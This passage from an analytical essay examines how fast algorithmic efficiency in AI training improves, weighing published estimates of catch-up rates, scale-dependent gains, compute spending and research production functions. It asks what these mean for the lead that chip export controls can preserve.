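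Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and design with a statistical fit. One critic has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated total efficiency gain by a factor of about ten, from 22,000 times to 2,200 times. Spread over ten years, that would lower the annual gain only from 2.7 times to 2.2 times.

A bigger limitation is that accuracy at predicting text reflects only pretraining, so it can miss other gains in capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), figures Anthropic published in December 2026 show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical prediction error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Prediction error can also improve faster than capability. METR, an independent organization that evaluates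 AI models, estimates that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while improvement on measures of capability has not sped up to match.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure the finished model. Their drawback is a short useful life, because a benchmark that GPT-2 could attempt is one on which every recent model scores close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale:

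score = S(a × (capability − difficulty)).

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and a sets how steeply scores rise on a particular benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both models' tests. The estimated capability is 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

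They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the gain from additional compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays fixed, a rise in b allows compute to fall by a factor of

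e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This sixfold figure is sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Using Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

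Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving them across the board, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the work. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gives the example of Qwen3, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, so it would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so the comparison shows where Qwen3 is better but not where it is worse. This is a limited problem for export controls, because the skills that developers train for are mostly the ones that governments care about too.

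### The case for sixteenfold or more

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. The paper divides an index that averages about ten benchmarks into levels. For each level, it finds every model from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the falling compute. The median fall across levels was sixteenfold per year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was nearly sixtyfold.

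Among the capability levels that counted toward the average, the compute needed fell about ninefold a year in the slowest case and about 30,000-fold in the fastest. The fastest series began with Grok 3, a model for which Elon Musk's company xAI had used a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, by outside estimates. That drop was too large to come from discoveries made within the week.

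Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who coauthored the sixfold estimate, turned this into a general objection. He argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result, and that their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the starting model wasted compute, part of the measured fall comes from removing that waste. Shah suggested separate rates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

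When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that one or two models out of dozens had still moved the average a lot. He kept his other reservations: that later models are better tuned to benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that many recent models reason at length before answering.

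The reservation about reasoning seems the most serious. As a check, the author compared two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls roughly fortyfold a year. But it wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to use. Some of the measured saving in training compute was therefore offset by extra compute at inference, which a buyer short of chips has to supply for every question.

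The two sides were closer than their argument suggested. Both forecast how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, would fall in the year after its release in September 2025. The author predicted a twentyfold fall and Shah about thirteenfold. Ho and colleagues had run a similar calculation in an appendix, with a median of about tenfold and a range of 2 to 400. They considered that method less reliable than their main one, although the main one takes its value of k from only twelve models. MIRI gives an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200 for its own twentyfold forecast. About tenfold a year is a reasonable central guess for catching up with a well-made model, but fourfold or thirtyfold would not be surprising.

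### Which rate matters for export controls

Catch-up efficiency is how much less compute a follower will need next year to match the leading developer's current capabilities. How much more the leader could get next year from the same compute is a separate question with a different answer.

Catch-up efficiency is easier to observe than progress at the frontier, since it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of compute. Measuring progress at the frontier requires a comparison with training runs that never happened, such as one of today's size using the methods of 2020, so researchers have to extrapolate from small models.

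Unlike leaders, followers also start out knowing that the capability is possible, and often roughly how someone achieved it. They can train on text that the leader's model has written. A leader, meanwhile, may need much more compute for each further improvement than for the last, at least until somebody finds a better method. These differences tend to make catching up faster than progress at the frontier.

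If the controls are meant to stop China from reaching a capability that American models already have, the relevant rate is the catch-up rate, which is r in the earlier formula for how long a follower takes to catch up. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 15 months if it falls sixfold, 10 months if sixteenfold and under 7 months if sixtyfold. Shah's distinction also matters here, because the models that American officials most want to keep ahead are the best ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rates inflated by wasteful models therefore make the controls look weaker than they are.

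The frontier rate matters when export controls are meant to preserve a lead. If a follower takes ten months to match today's best model, the remaining gap depends on how much the leader has improved in that time. The catch-up rate is enough to estimate whether China will ever have a model as good as today's GPT, but estimating how far behind China will be in 2028 requires both rates.

### Where the gains came from

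All these rates describe efficiency as a function of time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to specific inventions, but had trouble accounting for it.

They began by undoing improvements in a small modern transformer, such as a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or a newer way of encoding word order. For each one, they measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7 times relative to an older design, the combined gain was only 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, including better data, the total gain at small scale stayed under 100 times.

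The missing gains appeared when the team varied the size of the models. Before the transformer, the standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes, with transformers of up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, which takes larger models. When the team extended the two curves to about 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, they found that the LSTM would need 352 times as much.

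A second change also mattered more at large scale. With a fixed budget of operations, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a rule that favored bigger models. Two years later, Google DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that model size and text should grow together. The two rules give similar results on small budgets and diverge on large ones, by a factor of about 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The remaining improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted, whose value hardly depends on scale, contribute about 2.6:

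352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The transformer and the change of rule account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to 2.1 times a year. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the same decade of research cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20, which is less than hardware improved over ten years.

If a method's advantage grows with scale, developers who keep enlarging their training runs will see algorithmic progress every year, measured as effective compute "relative to 2012," even if nobody invents anything. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that transformers with mixture of experts, trained on ever more compute, improve 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

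The study extrapolates far beyond the model sizes the team trained, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the figure of 352 considerably. It also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became important, and it measures accuracy at predicting text, which is a poor way to detect the value of better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested data more directly, using small models. It compared the gains from improving the model's design, from GPT-2 to a recent open model, with the gains from replacing 2019 web text with a carefully filtered collection from 2025. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading, most progress in the pretraining era came from better data engineering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that data quality could explain most of the gain, and that changing the assumptions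 behind the published rates can shift some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

The leading Chinese laboratories train at well above the scale needed to benefit from these methods. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 250 times as many operations as the 2023 scale at which the transformer's advantage reaches 352. Scale-dependence therefore does little to help the controls, because the developers whose runs are too small to get most of the benefit are mostly academics and startups.

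### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders have had to estimate the training compute of most leading American models. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) gave an unusual insider's account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

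The online post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the count includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. The analyst Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the company's Opus 4 models and lowered the guess after reading the disclosure.

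Kaplan's statement is one company's claim about its own products, and it doesn't include a breakdown of how much each improvement contributed. Still, Anthropic knows how much compute it used, and its chief executive has argued for strict chip controls, so it had no obvious motive to play down the role of compute. Scale-dependence is also less of a problem for a company's internal figures than for the historical ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. The scale of training changes little in that time, so most of a measured gain would come from new methods.

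If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the published rates would be unaffected, because they depend only on ratios. If the overestimates grew over time, efficiency has been improving faster than the published rates suggest. Either way, the disclosure makes training compute look like a worse proxy for capability, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in the diffusion rule.

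If training a capability takes 10^26 operations today, dividing by the annual rate once for each year gives the number it would take later. The last column converts that number into the H100s needed to complete the training in 100 days, which is 29,000 today.

| Annual fall | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 3,200 |
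| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | about 110 |

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the run after two years is still more than three times the size of V3's. At sixfold it is slightly smaller than V3's, and at sixteenfold about 14 ordinary eight-chip servers could do it. The choice between published estimates therefore determines whether the run is a project for a large company or for a university department. The table also assumes a steady fall. If a few rare inventions supply most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate they did between 2012 and 2023, the requirement may barely move for a year or two and then drop all at once.

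## Do better algorithms replace chips or make them more valuable?

When a new method lowers the compute needed for a capability, developers can reach that capability with fewer chips or use the same number of chips to train a more capable model. Critics of the export controls tend to stress the first effect, and supporters the second.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can do the other's work, and complements if each makes the other more productive. Suppose one developer has 1,000 chips and another has 10,000, and a new method substitutes for chips by doing the work of 5,000 of them for anyone who uses it. The small developer would then have the equivalent of 6,000 chips and the large one 15,000, so the large one's lead would shrink from tenfold to 2.5-fold.

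Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by their efficiency, so a method that doubles efficiency gives a developer with 1,000 chips the equivalent of 2,000 and a developer with 10,000 the equivalent of 20,000. The larger developer still has a tenfold lead. Each additional chip also adds twice as much effective compute as before, which makes the method and chips complements. But a developer whose target once required 10,000 chips now needs only 5,000, so the method still replaces chips for anyone with a fixed target.

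The Cipher Brief reported that Chinese companies are "rapidly decoupling AI progress from sheer hardware volume" and, in the same article, quoted Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, as saying that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". The two claims are compatible because a company trying to match last year's best model has a fixed target, unlike one trying to build the best model in the world.

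### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this into a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations, which produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better hardware and better algorithms both reduce the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Both also increase the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. In their example of the access effect, training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

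They then follow three groups: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics. As efficiency improves, the big spenders reach a new capability first. The moderate spenders reach it later, and the individuals and academics later still, but by then the big spenders have moved on to something better.

People in the debate over export controls draw stronger conclusions from the model than it supports. It assumes only that more investment gives better performance and that everyone has the same methods. These assumptions imply that the largest investors reach each capability first, but not how much sooner. Pilz and colleagues note that they make no claim about the real slopes of the curves they draw.

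Like Rhodium, Lin and Heim expected American companies to train more powerful models with DeepSeek's discoveries. In The Wire China, they added the condition that the companies hadn't already made similar discoveries in private. If an American company already knew a method, it learned nothing from DeepSeek's paper, while its smaller rivals learned something useful. In that case, publication produced an access effect but no performance effect among the leading companies.

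### How much time does a compute lead buy?

The simplest estimate of how long a follower takes to catch up assumes that its chip stock stays fixed. A more realistic one lets both sides add chips. Suppose the follower has effective compute E today and the leader has k times as much. Both use the same algorithms, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g each year as they add chips and improve their methods. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, when

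E × g^T = k × E, which gives T = ln k / ln g.

E cancels out, so the lag stays constant as long as k and g do. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery and its wide reproduction, during which governments can prepare.

Suppose both sides' chip stocks grow 2.5 times a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, g is 7.5 and a tenfold lead is worth about fourteen months. If efficiency improves sixfold, g is 15 and the same lead is worth about ten months. The table also includes the sixteenfold rate, from the higher end of the published estimates.

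| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Lag from a 3-fold lead | Lag from a 10-fold lead | Lag from a 30-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.5 | 7 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 6 times | 15 | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 40 | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |

Faster efficiency gains don't change the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, but they shorten how long the leader stays ahead. In every row of the tenfold column, the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, but the follower's lag falls from 14 months to 7. That gives the leader half as much time to, for example, fix software before the follower can attack it with an equally good model.

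The time lag grows with the logarithm of the lead, so a government would need a hundredfold lead to double the lag it gets from a tenfold lead.

Export controls can also slow the growth of the follower's chip stock, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute. Each year the leader's stock quadruples, the follower's doubles, and both improve their efficiency threefold. The follower's effective compute then grows sixfold a year, so it needs about 15 months to match the leader's current model. After two years the compute lead has grown to fortyfold, and matching the leader's newest model takes about 25 months. Pilz and colleagues expected the compute gap to widen somewhat, because the largest investors had been raising their spending fastest. If efficiency gains speed up, controls can preserve the lag only if the compute gap keeps growing.

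A country with more compute can also run more AI agents, regardless of how far its rival's models lag in quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but put the American advantage in total compute at roughly tenfold. Efficiency gains don't reduce this advantage in the way they reduce the lag in quality. If each agent needs half as much compute, both countries can run twice as many, and the ratio stays at ten. The value of this advantage depends on how much useful work there is for the extra agents.

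### Secret methods and gains that need scale

The lag formula assumes that both sides have the same algorithms, but Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have become much more secretive. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mostly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another team finds them independently.

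If efficiency improves threefold a year and the follower learns each method a year late, the leader's methods are always three times as good. A tenfold lead in chips then becomes a thirtyfold lead in effective compute, and with g at 7.5 the lag grows from 14 months to 20. Secrecy can therefore add about as much time as tripling the chip lead. If the follower instead kept secret methods three times as good as the leader's, the lag would fall to about seven months. The leading American companies benefit because DeepSeek publishes its methods and they mostly don't, but they would lose that benefit if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing.

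The formula also assumes that a new method helps everyone by the same factor, which is not true of the transformer. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish "compute-dependent" innovations, which help disproportionately at large scale, from "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale.

Suppose a new method is worth a factor of ten at the leader's scale but only five at the follower's. The lead doubles from tenfold to twentyfold, and with g at 7.5 the lag grows to 18 months. Chip controls would then do more than their supporters usually claim, because they would also deny China part of the benefit of published research. But the leading Chinese laboratories already train at a scale where the transformer's advantage is very large. The next important method would hurt them only if it needed more compute than they can gather for a single run,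 and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

Some methods help the follower more, as DeepSeek's workaround for slow links did. If such a method doubled the follower's effective computing power and did nothing for the leader's, a tenfold lead would become fivefold and the lag would fall from 14 months to about 10. But in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, Epoch AI expects DeepSeek V3's compressed memory, shared experts and load balancing between experts to help even at scales nobody has tried yet.

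### Flattening returns and capabilities with a ceiling

The same lag in months can mean a large difference in capability or hardly any. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a method that doubles efficiency adds about six points at every budget, and developers spending $10 million and $100 million stay 20 points apart.

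As returns to training compute diminish, the performance gap between leading and trailing models narrows in percentage points. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that each additional dollar of training compute brings less improvement than the last, and that "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will therefore approach the performance of the best. Suppose a leader has ten times as much effective compute as a follower, and the share of tasks a model gets wrong halves with every tenfold increase. If the follower's error rate is 40 percent, the leader's is 20 percent. After both increase their effective compute a hundredfold, the rates are 10 and 5 percent. The leader still has ten times as much effective compute, but the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to five.

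Whether the smaller gap matters depends on the work. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that fails on 10 percent of steps finishes the job 12 percent of the time, and a model that fails on 5 percent finishes it 36 percent of the time. Models can therefore score similarly on a test of single questions but differ greatly in how well they work alone. Pilz and colleagues add that in direct competition, such as financial trading, a slight advantage can be worth a great deal. The same is presumably true of some military uses.

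For other tasks, improvement beyond a certain level has no use. Pilz and colleagues cite reading handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s. Once the leader reaches that level, the performance effect stops but the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. A compute lead then only delays when others reach the same performance. After that, the leader's extra chips no longer give it a better model, though it can still run more copies.

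Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that many commercial users already have little need for the best models. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use models from many companies, and measured each model on an index of test scores. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7, but models scoring about 0.6 or below processed 90 percent of the text. Programmers used models that averaged 0.51, and translators used models that averaged 0.32. A rival whose models were a year behind would be at almost no disadvantage in translation.

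Governments may still need frontier models even if many commercial customers don't. Customers on OpenRouter weigh quality against price, but a military planner looking for flaws in an enemy's network may not care about price at all. Amodei also raises the possibility that a temporary lead could become permanent if AI systems eventually help to build better ones. Even a ten-month lead might then be decisive.

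### Do companies spend the savings on more chips?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited Jevons's paradox after the release of R1 to argue that cheaper AI would increase demand for computing.

Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If efficiency improves by a factor of a and sellers cut prices by the same factor, buyers want a^ε times as much AI output. Each unit of output needs only 1/a as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

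a^ε / a = a^(ε − 1).

Total compute use therefore rises only if the elasticity, ε, is above 1. When efficiency doubles, compute use rises by 41 percent if ε is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if ε is 0.5.

Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity from daily price differences between companies that host the same model. They got values just above one and concluded that Jevons's paradox had limited scope in the short run. Even those values may be too high for the whole market, because a customer who switches to a cheaper host doesn't add to total demand. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's traffic, found inelastic demand overall but some evidence of the paradox among very cheap models, which developers had started to use for many more tasks.

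These estimates measure how customers react to price changes over days or months, before they have had time to invent new uses. They also don't capture savings that customers spend on better AI rather than more AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price paid per token barely changed, because customers moved to better models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) similarly found that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, but that flagship prices show no steady fall.

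Customers may also be using more tokens for each request. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. The paper's statistical tests couldn't establish that lower prices caused the increase, and agents may have taken on harder work.

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies devote their efficiency gains entirely to training smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources". Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion but warned against relying on the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total consumption, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces it. Epoch AI looked instead to the history of computing. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold.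 Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of American GDP in 2000. That share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI thinks AI spending would follow the same path if progress stalled at the level of chatbots, but would keep rising if AI could replace human labor, on which the United States spends about 60 percent of GDP.

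Spending has risen very fast so far. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $250 billion in all of 2024. The companies expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. These totals include buildings and Amazon's warehouses as well as chips, but Google said that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure. Meta expects its Muse AI to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but it still raised the lower end of its spending forecast for 2026.

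The investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 were therefore wrong about demand over the next two years. Demand for chips grew rapidly alongside large efficiency gains. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the boom, since companies might have spent as much or more without it, but it is what one would expect if chips and better algorithms are complements. The same logic applies in China, where better methods make each chip that the controls keep out more useful to a laboratory and give the laboratory more reason to pay a smuggler for one.

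The financial limit that Amodei mentioned has come closer. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 70 percent in a year, and that every company except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $500 billion in market value after its October results. Microsoft's finance chief, however, said that demand still exceeded supply.

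Evidence from chip rental prices is mixed. Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that the rent for an H100, by then a four-year-old chip, rose 22 percent in the month to September 7, to $3.28 an hour, because newer chips were scarce. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A few weeks of falling rents don't establish a trend, but a lasting glut would weaken Gregory Allen's argument that every chip Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another customer.

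## Does finding better algorithms itself take compute?

Researchers use chips to test methods for reducing the compute a capability needs. If the tests take a lot of compute, export controls slow a country's algorithmic progress as well as its training runs. If the tests take little, a laboratory with talented researchers can make up for much of its chip shortage with better algorithms.

### From an idea to a training run

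A researcher starts with an idea, such as a different way to encode word order, and trains a small model with and without it. If the idea helps, the laboratory repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, because some methods that help small models do nothing for big ones. It then extrapolates the trend to the size of the planned run. Kaplan writes that a model's error in predicting text is useful for such forecasts. Anthropic has a team for this work, Science of Scaling. Air Street Press's *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's purpose as reducing uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

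*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now repeat in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory over many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

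Barnett found that a laboratory with only eight H100s could have produced about half of the innovations, and concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But the estimate counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. Barnett acknowledges that this leaves out failed ideas and most later large-scale tests, which probably use most of the compute. The number of operations used in published experiments is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, or about a month's work for 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek could run experiments of that size for one idea, but not for hundreds at once.

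### What share of compute goes to experiments?

Published estimates of the share of research and development (R&D) compute that goes to experiments differ widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, which would make experiments a quarter of the total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relies instead on an Epoch AI analysis, which found that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. The paper takes training to be a tenth of R&D compute, which leaves nine tenths for experiments. Definitions may explain some of the difference, since a large trial run that never becomes a product could count as either research or training.

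In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing some of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work took about 12 percent of the company's R&D compute in one week of July. This figure doesn't show how Anthropic divides its chips between experiments and final training runs.

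If nine tenths is closer to the truth, a shortage of chips hurts research much more than it hurts the final training run.

### Researchers and experiments as inputs

Economists describe the search for better algorithms with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Whitfill and Wu use this one:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute used for research, L is research labor, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets harder as algorithms improve. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. F combines the two inputs into a single quantity of research effort:

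F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If salaries rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can replace experiments with more careful thought about which ones to run. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the compute to test their ideas. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

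The table gives both inputs equal weight and starts from a laboratory with one unit of each.

| σ | Research effort with a tenth of the compute | Researchers needed to make up for the lost compute | Research effort with 100 times the labor and the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 percent | no number is enough | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 percent | 10 times as many | 10 times |
| 2 | 43 percent | 2.8 times as many | 30 times |

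At σ = 2, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute could keep up in research by employing about three times as many equally good researchers, which China might manage. At σ = 0.5, no amount of hiring would let the country keep up.

### Why Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four laboratories responded to changing prices. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024, for 27 yearly observations in total. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rent of the chips each company was probably using. They then fitted

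ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The fit gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments instead of operations. If a test is informative only near the size of the model it is meant to improve, a laboratory whose models grow tenfold needs ten times the compute to run the same number of tests. On this measure, the cost of experiments rose faster than the cost of staff because models grew so quickly. Wages still fell as a share of the laboratories' spending, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable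 from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

The data don't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no time series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. In their second version, the number of large experiments is research compute divided by training compute, apart from a fixed allowance for what smaller tests can reveal. Their assumption therefore holds one of the two inputs constant for a decade, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". An error in the assumed ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over the years.

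How much compute it takes to find better algorithms depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that a test at one small size would have badly undervalued the transformer, but they could see its advantage grow across a range of tiny models. Good extrapolation can apparently replace a lot of compute, although a laboratory still has to confirm the result before committing to a large run.

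### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiments are the bottleneck and work out what follows. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

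In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where E is experiment compute and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in compute then does damage twice, by slowing the growth of training runs and by slowing the discovery of better methods. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

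The researchers applied this model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In the model, agents that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

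The model implies that chip controls have a large effect, if it applies to China. Suppose the leader's compute quadruples every year and the follower's doubles. The follower's growth rate is half the leader's, so if the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, the follower's doubles every fourteen. That holds only if the follower discovers all its own methods. A Chinese laboratory that reads American papers, or hires people who know about unpublished work, benefits from experiments that American laboratories ran on their own chips.

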